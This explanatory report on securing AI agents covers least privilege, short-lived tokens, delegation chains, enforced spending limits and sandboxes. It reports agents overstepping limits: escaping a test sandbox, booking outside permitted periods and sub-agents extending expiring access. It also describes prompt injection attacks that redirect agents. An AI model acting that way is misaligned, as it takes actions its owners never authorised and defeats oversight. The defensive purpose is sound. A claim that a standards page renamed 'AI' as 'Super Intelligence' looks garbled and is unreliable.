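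The rule would also refuse the insider's patch, assuming that he has no right to install software across the company. That is the right outcome here, but many organisations want agents precisely so that staff can do things they couldn't do themselves, such as resetting a locked account. An organisation can allow this by giving staff a narrow right of their own, for instance to request an approved patch for their own laptop. If it instead stops checking the user's rights, anyone who can talk to the agent can again use all of the agent's rights.

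The other difficulty is that an agent triggered by an incoming email has no user whose rights can be checked. If the sender counted as the user, the agent couldn't act on an outsider's email, because outsiders have no rights. If the agent's owner counted as the user, the agent would act on every email with the owner's full rights. It is safer to give each trigger a small, fixed set of rights instead.

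### A permission table for the invoice agent

The clerk's request for more time to pay the stationery supplier shows how much the size of a grant matters. In the broad grant below, the invoice agent runs under the finance manager's account, while the minimal grant covers only this request. Both are illustrations, and a real finance system would have many more entries.

| Resource | Broad grant | What a takeover could do | Minimal grant | What a takeover could do |
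|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Read and change all | Copy every supplier's prices, alter amounts owed | Read this supplier's overdue invoices | Read the same invoices |
| Supplier records | Read and change all | Redirect future payments to another bank account | Read this supplier's email address | Read the same address |
| Email | Read the manager's mailbox, write to anyone | Impersonate the manager, send files to outsiders | Send one message to this supplier | Send one misleading message to this supplier |
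| Payments | Create and approve | Pay an attacker | None | Nothing |
| Finance folders | Read and change all | Copy or destroy contracts and payroll files | None | Nothing |
| Permissions | Grant access to others | Give an attacker lasting access | None | Nothing |

In this example, a hidden instruction would most likely come from the supplier, who wrote part of the invoice. Under the minimal grant, the supplier could make the agent send back the supplier's own invoices, which it already has. The supplier might still learn something from internal notes on the record, such as a remark that the company is short of cash, so the database should return only the fields the agent needs. The supplier could also make the agent promise immediate payment, and then hold the company to that promise. Least privilege cannot prevent this, because the agent must be able to email the supplier to do its task.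 The later section on limits covers rules for what a message may contain and where data may flow.

An ordinary mail system may let an agent send email but have no permission that limits it to one message to one address. The harness then has to check the recipient and count the messages. Companies should not assume that the software they build agents with does this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that their default settings commonly control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call.

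The minimal grant also goes out of date as soon as the clerk asks about another supplier. Accounts staff will not write a new table for each request, so researchers have tried to automate the task.

### Research on per-task permissions

*Progent*, from UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore, is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It blocks any tool call that matches no rule in its policy, which lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

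1. An LLM reads the request, before any outside text arrives, and writes the first policy. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The LLM proposes new rules that allow the agent to read emails and post to Slack. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. It finds that the new one allows calls that the old one blocked, so the change needs approval.
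3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the LLM proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule for sending email, so *Progent* blocks the call. If the hidden text also fools the LLM into proposing such a rule, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion.
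5. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

An LLM writes the rules, but ordinary code enforces them and decides whether a change would expand the set of permitted calls. Between approvals, that set can therefore only shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested *Progent* on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Their charts show about the same level of task completion with and without the system. In these runs, the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

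The baseline came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easy to fool by later standards. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without *Progent* and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is still large, but an organisation with a recent model should not expect the headline 39-point improvement.

*Progent* also assumes that the user is honest. It derives the first policy from the request, so the insider who asked for a log clean-up might well receive permission for it. Attacks that stay within the task's own privileges, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product, are also out of scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assessed an earlier version, objected that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hidden text could loosen the rules during an update. The solver's check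 addresses the second objection only if whoever approves expansions examines them.

An agent with broad privileges can still have a low attack rate, because the model may ignore the attacker's hidden text and never try the forbidden call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured privileges directly by testing whether five defences, including *Progent*, would allow calls that AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks did not need. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. An attacker's call would use the same tool for changing standing payments, but with a different payment and recipient, so a defence that checks only the tool's name cannot tell the two calls apart.

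*Ajar* weights each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A defence's score is the total weight of the unnecessary calls it allows, divided by the total weight of all the unnecessary calls it is tested on. Suppose there are two such calls, a balance check with weight 1 and a transfer to a stranger with weight 27. A simple count would give 50% to a defence that allows either one, but the weighted score is 1/28 (about 4%) if it allows only the balance check and 27/28 (about 96%) if it allows only the transfer.

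The five defences left very different amounts of privilege open. Two had almost the same score, but the slightly stricter one had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher. The scores also changed when Sharma and colleagues switched the model making the decisions or asked the same questions again. A buyer who sees a single figure for such a product should ask which model produced it.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared restricting agents' permissions by role with restricting them by task. He wrote 600 requests for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, and weighted each permission by its risk. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, compared with granting every permission. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions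 each task needed raised this to 84.4%, but 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they required. That was more than double the 10% maximum he had set in advance for real use. The model will also grant too many permissions if an attacker can tamper with the task description. The study is one independent researcher's work on synthetic data, so the gap between roles and tasks is more informative than the exact percentages.

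Another approach is to train the agent to choose less powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents commonly pick a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a weaker one has temporarily failed. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Tu and Tu used training to reduce a small model's use of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points. They present the training as a supplement to permission checks and sandboxes, which seems right because an injected instruction works by changing what the model chooses.

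### Knowing the minimum in advance

The usual objection to least privilege is that nobody can know an agent's minimum privileges beforehand, and that an agent with tight permissions is useless. Evidence supports both claims. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes specifying a policy as an unsolved problem, and in Noyan's test the agent lacked a necessary permission for a fifth of its tasks, which would soon irritate users.

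Sometimes a task has no single minimum permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Two permissions can each be just enough for a task but allow different things beyond it. For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either a BigQuery permission that covers 286 operations and allows changes to data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across 27 services. The first carries a greater risk of damage to data, and the second a greater risk of leaks. Xu found such cases in about 30% of the tasks he constructed for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, and in 3.2% of those for Google's resources. He generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates may differ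 in everyday use.

A vendor's own risk rating may not be enough to choose between permissions. For one task in Microsoft's table, an agent could be given a permission that reaches 355 parts of the system or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft rates both at its highest privilege level. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

But an organisation doesn't need the exact minimum to gain most of the protection. The accounts department can't predict which suppliers the clerk will ask about next month, but it knows that an agent for chasing invoices never needs to approve a payment or grant access to others. Those rights are among the most damaging in the table above, and they are also the easiest to rule out in advance. The *Progent* results are consistent with this. The first policy, which the LLM wrote from the user's request alone, was enough to reduce successful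 attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

The agent can also start with few rights and ask for more. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of *Progent*'s policy updates were expansions that would have needed approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, in which an agent has a small baseline of rights and may borrow others within a range its owner has set. Each extra right carries a penalty that the agent can see and that rises with the right's power, and some combinations are forbidden. They have not tested it and say how well it works is an open question. Any such scheme also depends on people reading the requests they approve.

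The 37-point gap in *Ajar* suggests that how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on how well it is designed. Shi and colleagues saw the same with a cruder defence that removed whole tools from the agent. It blocked more legitimate work than *Progent* and let more attacks through, because it could not allow a tool for one recipient and refuse it for another.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as programming. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories, where the documentation often contains real commands that a programmer would want the agent to run. It still recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test cannot also change the system that builds and releases the software.

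The agencies want to confine agents to well-defined, low-risk tasks, and for such tasks somebody in the organisation should be able to write down roughly what access the agent needs. If nobody can, it is better to start with the NCSC's question of whether the process needs AI at all than to grant broader access.

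## Time-limited access: how long an agent may hold it

The invoice agent needs about a minute to look up what the company owes its stationery supplier. If the agent's key still works a year later, anyone who copies the key during that year gets the same access. ASD and its partners therefore want organisations to limit how long an agent holds its rights as well as what those rights cover, and to replace static secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The NCSC also favours short-lived credentials where possible in its August advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

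"Temporary access" can mean any of three measures, which deal with different problems:

- Expiring credentials: a key stops working after a set time, which mainly limits a thief.
- Just-in-time access: an agent receives an extra privilege for the one step that needs it and then loses it, which limits what a manipulated or overreaching agent can do the rest of the time.
- Per-request checks: a system decides afresh at each call whether the agent may make it, so a change in the rules takes effect at once.

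An organisation can easily issue short-lived tokens without limiting what an agent may do or how long it keeps access overall. For example, an agent might hold a 15-minute token that lets it approve any payment, and renew that token all day.

### The life of a short-lived token

An access token is data that represents permission to use a particular system. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft that NIST wrote for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, describes how such tokens should work. Over its lifetime, a token for the invoice agent would work roughly as follows.

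1. Request: the harness proves the agent's identity to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for the right to read one supplier's overdue invoices.
2. Issue: the server checks its policy and creates a token. The token contains the agent's identity, the permitted operations (its scope), the one system that should accept it (its audience) and an expiry time. The server signs all of this with a secret key, so that nobody can alter the token unnoticed.
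3. Use: the harness sends the token with its query. The database verifies the signature, audience, scope and expiry time before it returns the invoice. The mail server would refuse the same token, because its audience is the database.
4. Expiry: after, say, 15 minutes, the database refuses the token and the harness has to request another.
5. Revocation: if somebody suspects theft, the server cancels the token early.

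The harness should always keep the token out of the model's input. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could lead the model to include the token in an email.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum lifetime of one hour for most tokens and a shorter one for riskier systems. They asked reviewers to comment on the one-hour figure, so it may change in the final version. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for shared research infrastructure, notes that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetime.

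Revocation is less dependable than expiry. Many systems verify a token from its signature alone, without contacting the server that issued it, so they still accept the token after the server has cancelled it. They could check with the server each time, but AARC points out that this adds a network request to every use, may cause delays and makes the system dependent on the issuer being available. A short lifetime avoids most of these problems because the token soon expires whether or not anyone cancels it.

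None of this helps if an attacker steals the server's signing key, because the attacker can then create new tokens at will. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that cloud providers replace signing keys at least every 30 days if several customers share them, and at least every three months if each customer has its own. For systems on an organisation's own premises, they recommend replacing the keys at least once a year.

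### How much expiry helps

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment during its life, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full lifetime, so on average it is half the lifetime. The table's figures apply if nobody notices the theft and the thief makes two calls a second.

| Credential lifetime | Average time left after theft | Calls the thief can make |
|---|---|---|
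| One year | About 182 days | About 31.5 million |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 900 |

Replacing a one-year key with a 15-minute token cuts the time a thief can use a stolen credential by a factor of about 35,000. But a thief who can make 900 calls in those 15 minutes can still copy 900 invoices, and a fraudulent payment may take only one call. This reduction also applies only to a single theft, because an intruder who stays inside the system where the agent stores its tokens can copy each new one.

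For high-risk uses, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use tokens. They also recommend proof of possession, in which the server ties each token to a private key that the agent keeps, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Token expiry gives far less protection against an agent that misbehaves within its session. The authorisation server would normally renew the agent's token, because the request comes from a correctly identified agent. An agent making two calls a second for eight hours would use 32 consecutive 15-minute tokens and make 57,600 calls, all with valid credentials.

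### Refresh tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

Few employees would tolerate logging in every 15 minutes to keep an agent working. Authorisation servers therefore often issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the harness exchanges for new access tokens. This also helps security, because a provider can cancel the refresh token to stop the supply of new access tokens without having to make every access token revocable. However, a thief with the refresh token can also keep obtaining access tokens, so the refresh token's lifetime is the one that matters in the table.

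In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers took both access and refresh tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The theft began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke every active access and refresh token for the application. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

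The cause was the theft of the tokens, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. They do not explain how the attackers got the tokens from Salesloft, and they report no sign that anyone manipulated the chat agent's model. The case is therefore evidence about the access companies give to AI products, and an ordinary scheduling tool with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves.

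Twelve days passed between the first known use of the tokens and their revocation. A one-hour access token would have expired on the day of its theft, but a refresh token can remain useful until it is revoked or expires. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention the theft. Google issued a public warning six days later, and on 28 August it added that other Drift integrations were affected and that customers should treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

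The attackers searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud service. A company that had pasted a permanent key into a support case months earlier had given them another way in, whereas an expired token would have been useless to them.

### Raising privileges for one step

Just-in-time access addresses the risk that an agent with valid credentials does something it shouldn't. ASD and its partners recommend it for high-impact or privileged actions. They also want the agent to prove its identity again before every privileged call, and the organisation to revoke elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends.

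An agent that looks up supplier records all day might correct about 20 of them. If each correction takes a minute, the agent needs permission to change records for 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 1.4% of the time. If it holds that permission permanently, a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details could succeed at any moment. Just-in-time access, which grants the permission only while a correction is being made, would usually block the change.

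The 1.4% figure is too optimistic if the agent can get the extra right just by asking, because a hidden instruction can lead the model to ask too. As with the list of rights for a task, something other than the model has to decide whether to grant it. For example, the authorisation server could require an open correction request from a member of staff. The extra right should also cover only the record being corrected. Otherwise, an attacker could use a legitimate correction to one supplier's record to change another's.

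### Checking permission at every request

The joint guidance describes a scenario in which old permission decisions let an attacker misuse an agent. An organisation deploys an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and calls internal tools to look up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes control of the component. Because the agent still relies on the permission decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The organisation has not properly separated its agents, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds, gains access to data and manipulates payments.

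ASD and its partners recommend a central policy decision point, a service that holds the organisation's access rules and verifies identity and authorisation for each request. The harness or the tool sends each call to the service, which returns "allow" or "refuse". The harness or the tool then enforces that decision.

In the scenario, the decision point would receive the scheduling component's request to change a customer's account, along with the identities of the component and the agent, the ticket number and the operation. It would refuse the request under a rule that limits the component to reading appointment times. If the organisation only discovered the compromise later, it could remove the component's rights in one place, and the next call would fail. With stored decisions, staff would have to find and clear every copy of the old "allow", or restart the agents.

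Checking each request still depends on having a sound policy, however. This organisation never properly reviewed what the scheduling component needed. If it had copied the same broad grant into a central policy, the decision point would have approved each of the attacker's requests. Per-request checks prevent an organisation from relying on an outdated decision, but it still needs to apply least privilege when choosing which permissions to grant.

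An access token stores a permission decision until it expires, so a company that relies only on 15-minute tokens may be acting on permissions that are up to 15 minutes out of date. It can use the token to establish who the agent is and the most it may do, and also use a decision point to check whether each call may go ahead.

Checking every call adds a similar burden to checking revocation at each use. A hundred agents each making two calls a second would need 200 decisions a second, and if the service fails, they must either stop or continue unchecked. The agencies' general advice to make systems fail safely suggests that they should stop. An organisation that cannot check every call could reuse a decision for a minute when the agent reads harmless data, and require a new one for every payment, deletion or change. This falls short of the agencies' advice, but it reserves the delay of a check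 on every call for actions where an outdated decision would do the most harm.

### Passing access to sub-agents

Time limits are hard to maintain when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the invoice agent creates a sub-agent to search old emails and gives it a copy of its own token. As with an agent that runs under an employee's account, nobody can tell the two apart in the logs or cut off one without the other.

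ASD and its partners want organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is the list of who gave which rights to whom, and until when. For the email search, it might look like this:

| From | To | Rights | Granted | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Invoice agent | Read this supplier's invoices and emails, send one email | 10:00 | 10:15 |
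| Invoice agent | Search sub-agent | Read this supplier's emails | 10:12 | 10:15 |

If the invoice agent asks for a ten-minute grant at 10:12, the authorisation server should shorten it to three minutes. In general, a sub-agent's access should end at the earliest expiry time in the chain, and it should have no more rights than the agent that created it. Cancelling the clerk's grant should cancel every grant below it. Without these rules, an agent whose access was about to expire could create a sub-agent with a later expiry time and keep working through it.

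The agencies' wording is ambiguous and could mean that an agent may delegate without approval as long as it sets a time limit and records the grant. An organisation would be safer requiring both the records and a rule, set in advance, about which kinds of delegation it allows.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges also has to cover indirect routes. An agent can raise its own rights if it can edit the file containing its permission rules, or if it can assign roles to other agents and then give them instructions. The authorisation server and its rules therefore need to be beyond the agent's reach.

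A complete grant chain would show an investigator that the clerk's grant led to the search, but not whether a hidden instruction in an email influenced what the sub-agent did next. Delegation can also conflict with proof of possession, since a token tied to one agent's private key won't work for another agent. AARC warns that delegation may not be supported with such tokens. It is cleaner for each sub-agent to get its own token from the authorisation server, which adds another request but leaves a record.

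### Standards for agent identity and authorisation

Most of the technology for these measures already exists, but there is no settled standard for applying it to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how to apply it. The candidates include OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens; SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which can create, update and remove identities across several systems. The project would focus on agents inside an organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

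Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to issue and revoke agents' keys, whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how an agent can prove that it is acting on someone's behalf. They also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. That description still refers to the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE summarises the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but organisations deploying agents now will have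 to make their own choices before it appears.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, has more concrete rules. It uses OAuth for tools that an agent reaches over the web. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells identity software, says that under the July 2026 revision a separate authorisation server issues short-lived tokens, each valid for one MCP server.

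Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a buyer cannot assume that a product with MCP support checks permissions. Under the protocol, tools that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly should take their credentials from that computer's environment instead of using MCP's authorisation process. That credential could be a permanent key that a developer entered once and forgot.

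MCP's November 2025 revision added incremental scope consent, which lets an agent start with few rights and request more when a tool refuses a call. This is close to just-in-time access, which also requires the extra right to end after the step. Under incremental consent, the right lasts until the new token expires unless the agent gives it up sooner.

Model Context Protocol advises tools not to list refresh tokens, which provide long-lived access, among their requirements, on the grounds that these tokens serve the agent's software and the tool does not need them. The authorisation server is free to refuse them. The protocol's guidance also warns that a malicious program could claim to support refresh tokens in order to obtain them, and suggests that authorisation servers run their own checks before issuing any.

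### Long tasks and old systems

An agent that reconciles a year of invoices overnight will need access for longer than any sensible token lasts. If the token expires while the agent is updating records, it may leave half of them changed. But the agent has standing access again if the harness renews the token automatically and without limit.

One solution is to give the whole task an end time, say 6 a.m., and renew short-lived tokens only until then. At each renewal, the authorisation server can check that the task is still open and that its owner hasn't cancelled it. The agent should also finish one record before starting the next, so that it can stop at any renewal and resume later without leaving a record half-finished.

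If the task needs a refresh token, Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise protecting it more strongly than they would for a person's session. They recommend registering the device that uses the token, monitoring for signs of compromise and, where possible, using revocation and proof of possession. For higher-assurance work, an organisation may choose to make the agent authenticate again instead of using refresh tokens.

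Another protection is rotation, in which the server replaces a token each time someone uses it. If the old token appears again, two parties probably have copies, and the server can cancel all the related tokens. AARC warns that this can revoke legitimate tokens by mistake and needs extra care when work runs in parallel. This matters for agents because two sub-agents renewing the same token at the same moment would look like theft.

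Some older systems accept only a static key. The organisation can keep that key in a separate gateway and give the agent a short-lived token for the gateway, which checks each request and adds the key. The agent never holds the key, and staff can cut off its access without changing the key. However, a gateway that holds keys to many systems is an attractive target, as Salesloft was when it held tokens for hundreds of customers. The organisation should still change the static keys regularly and give each one as few rights as the old system allows. If the old system offers only a single key with full rights and the gateway cannot filter the agent's requests, the agent should not have access to that system.

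## Limits on what an agent may do and when

A privilege lets an agent carry out an operation, and constraints limit which uses of that operation the company permits, in what order, how often and at what hours. For example, a company can give its invoice agent the right to email one supplier for 15 minutes, but it needs constraints to limit how many emails the agent sends and what it promises in them, and to require it to check the invoice first.

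A system can check a privilege by comparing the agent's call with a list of rights. To check a constraint, it often also needs the time and a record of what the agent has already done, because the tenth payment of the day may look exactly like the first. The two overlap, since a right to pay up to £500 is both a narrow privilege and a constraint. But a company that has written down only its agents' rights probably has no rule about how many payments an agent may make in a day.

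### Instructions and enforced rules

ASD and its partners recommend giving an agent clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and also setting constraints that the agent cannot override. A rule such as "Never pay more than £500 without asking" can be implemented in either way. Including it as an instruction in the model's input makes larger payments less likely. The harness or the payment service can enforce it by checking the amount and refusing any call for more than £500, regardless of what the model has read.

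Prompt injection can lead a model away from its instructions, and the agencies warn that agents may also bypass them in pursuit of an objective. During long tasks, the harness may condense older material because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warned in its August advice that important constraints could be lost in this way and that organisations may need to repeat them. If the condensed text leaves out the £500 limit, the model continues without it even though nobody has attacked the system, whereas a limit set in the payment service still applies.

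Instructions are still worth writing. The NCSC wants them to cover what the agent should achieve, which actions it may take and when it should stop and ask. If its instructions leave out the £500 limit, an agent may keep attempting payments that the service refuses, and then try other ways to get the invoice paid.

People can bypass the safeguards built into a model, just as they can bypass instructions. Turner reports that the NCSC regards these safeguards as a baseline and suggests adding others, such as classifiers and deterministic provers, where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or actions into categories, such as harmless and suspicious, and it makes some mistakes. A deterministic prover uses logic to work out whether an action satisfies a written rule, much like the solver that compares policies in *Progent*. It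 is consistent, but it can check only precisely written rules, such as a payment limit. A rule against being rude to suppliers would be hard to write that precisely.

For rules that are hard to put into code, ASD and its partners suggest using a second agent to check each new task against policy before the first agent carries it out. The second agent also depends on a model that reads text, so a hidden instruction might mislead both agents, especially if they run on the same model. A company should treat this check as another classifier and keep its firm limits in code.

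iTnews reports that ASD wants such controls in the harness, but not every harness restricts an agent much. Some mainly add capability, such as Microsoft's MDASH, which, according to ASD, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find vulnerabilities in software and prove that they are real. By contrast, ASD defines a testing harness, in its November publication on test environments, as the controls, tools, monitoring and infrastructure that people use to constrain and observe an agent as well as to evaluate it. A buyer should therefore ask which limits a product enforces. The answer may have to come from a third company, since the Frontier Model Forum treats providers of tools and harnesses as a separate group from model developers and deployers.

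A limit in the harness applies only to calls that pass through it, and the agent must not be able to change that limit or its own permission rules. ASD and its partners recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints, which can reveal tampering. They also recommend safety policies at the API, the interface through which the agent calls a service. For example, a payment service that enforces its own ceiling will block a £5,000 payment that exceeds it, even if the harness has failed.

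### Limits that ordinary code can enforce

Suppose the accounts department lets an agent pay small invoices, which is a borderline case under the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The table shows how the company might limit the agent, using illustrative figures.

| Limit | Example | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Search invoices, search delivery records, make payments | Misuse of those three tools |
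| Payment ceiling | £500 per payment, to the supplier's recorded account | Many smaller payments |
| Spending cap | £2,000 in any 24 hours | Losses of £2,000 a day until someone notices |
| Rate cap | Ten payments an hour | One wrong payment |
| Time window | Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | An attack during office hours |
| Required order | Pay only after the invoice matches a delivery record | A payment based on a false delivery record |
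| Stop condition | End the task after three refused calls | Harm before the third refusal |

An allowlist needs maintenance. ASD and its partners want organisations to approve specific versions of tools and to verify regularly that they are secure. Otherwise, a supplier might add a bulk-export function to a search tool that could only look up one record when the organisation approved it. Entries can also be too general. If the list includes a tool that runs any command on the computer, the agent may be able to use it to do most of what the list is meant to prevent.

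The agencies also recommend deny lists, which name forbidden actions. Unlike an allowlist, a deny list permits any action its author forgot to include. It is therefore more useful as extra protection for a few actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, in case someone later makes the allowlist too broad.

A payment ceiling does little by itself. At ten payments of £500 an hour, an agent could spend £40,000 in an eight-hour day. The spending cap reduces that to £2,000. More generally:

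maximum loss = the smaller of (ceiling × payments per hour × hours) and (daily cap × days)

If nobody checks the payments for five working days, the first figure is £200,000 and the second is £10,000, so the company could lose up to £10,000. A company that sets a cap therefore also needs to decide how often somebody will check the payments.

If the cap resets at midnight and no time window restricts payments, the agent could spend £2,000 at 11.59 p.m. and another £2,000 two minutes later. Counting over any 24-hour period prevents this. Sub-agents should share one allowance so that an agent can't get around the cap by creating more of them. Two sub-agents might still check the allowance at the same moment and both spend the remaining £500, unless the payment service reserves the money before releasing each payment.

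ASD and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. The limits also help against sponge attacks, in which an attacker makes a system use up its computing power, memory or API calls. In the previous section's example, a thief with a stolen 15-minute token could make 900 calls on average before it expired. A limit of ten calls a minute would reduce that to 75. But an attacker who can trigger the agent could use up the allowance to stop legitimate work, so it is safer to give each user or trigger a separate allowance within the overall limit.

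Unlike an expiring credential, a time window opens again the next day. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests initially running experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The main benefit is that someone is there to respond. A window from nine to five on weekdays cuts an agent's running time from 168 hours a week to 40, or by about 76%, but the risk probably falls by less, since an attacker can send a malicious email during office hours.

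A permitted time window should cover both when an agent requests an action and when the action takes effect. Otherwise, an agent limited to weekday office hours could schedule a Saturday payment on Friday afternoon. The case of the gym assistant that reserved classes outside the permitted period shows why a service should enforce its own time limits rather than rely on a customer's agent to follow them. In its notice on that case, ASD listed poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely.

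Stop conditions are harder to define. The agencies want agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain, but ordinary code cannot measure uncertainty directly, and a model's own report of it may be wrong. The harness can instead count refused calls, steps, minutes and missing records. In The Straits Times, Tony Anscombe of ESET recommended defining what an agent may do after a refusal, and the harness can apply this advice as a rule based on such counts. For example, it could withdraw the payment tool after one refused payment but leave the two searches, so that the agent can still prepare a list for a member of staff. ASD and its partners call this kind of automatic restriction a trigger-action protocol.

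They also recommend explicit control flows to limit an agent's planning. The payment service could record each invoice as received, matched or paid, and accept a payment only for a matched invoice. A separate program would compare the invoice with the delivery record and mark it as matched if they agree, and the agent could not change that mark. The agent could still choose which invoice to handle first. If the company fixes every step in advance, however, it has built a conventional program and may not need an agent.

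### Sandboxes and network access

As the first section noted, press accounts differ on when the NCSC recommends a sandbox, but Turner's account helps to reconcile them. He reports that agents should always run in a sandbox, and that the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work is an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand. On this reading, even an agent doing low-risk work needs a sandbox, though not necessarily a disconnected one.

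Inside the sandbox, the NCSC wants organisations to deny network access by default where possible and allow only the connections an agent requires. This is easy for the invoice agent, which needs a database and a mail server. An agent that researches suppliers on the web may need sites that nobody can list beforehand. For these cases, the NCSC suggests a protocol-aware or service-aware proxy, an intermediary that examines the type or content of a request and can hold it for manual approval. With only a list of allowed addresses, an organisation could not let an agent download a program from a code-sharing site without also letting it upload company files to a stranger's account there. A proxy that can interpret the site's requests could allow the download and hold the upload.

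The NCSC's four-level scale of network restrictions runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with a model that the organisation hosts locally. Local hosting matters because an agent with a remote model has to send its input, including any private data, to the provider at every step. A similar scale for computing resources runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. The most restrictive levels would be excessive for an agent that only drafts replies to suppliers. The NCSC asks organisations to decide, before choosing controls, how much autonomy and risk they will accept.

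According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises separating three parts of the system where possible:

- Agent execution: the place where the agent's commands run.
- Supporting infrastructure: the services around it, which might include the proxy, the logs and the store of credentials.
- Inference services: the computers that run the model.

If an agent runs commands on the same machine that holds the stored keys, the allowlist and the logs, a command might read the keys, add a destination to the allowlist or delete the logs. If these are kept on separate machines with separate access rights, an attacker who controls the execution environment still has to get past another barrier to reach them. The NCSC suggests that a proxy add credentials to requests so that the agent never receives them, but this gives little protection if the agent can read the proxy's files.

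Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's did in July, when models got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox's configuration or software. It therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that they are set up correctly. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate also recommended overlapping controls, covering user inputs, tool integrations, data sources, model outputs and messages between agents.

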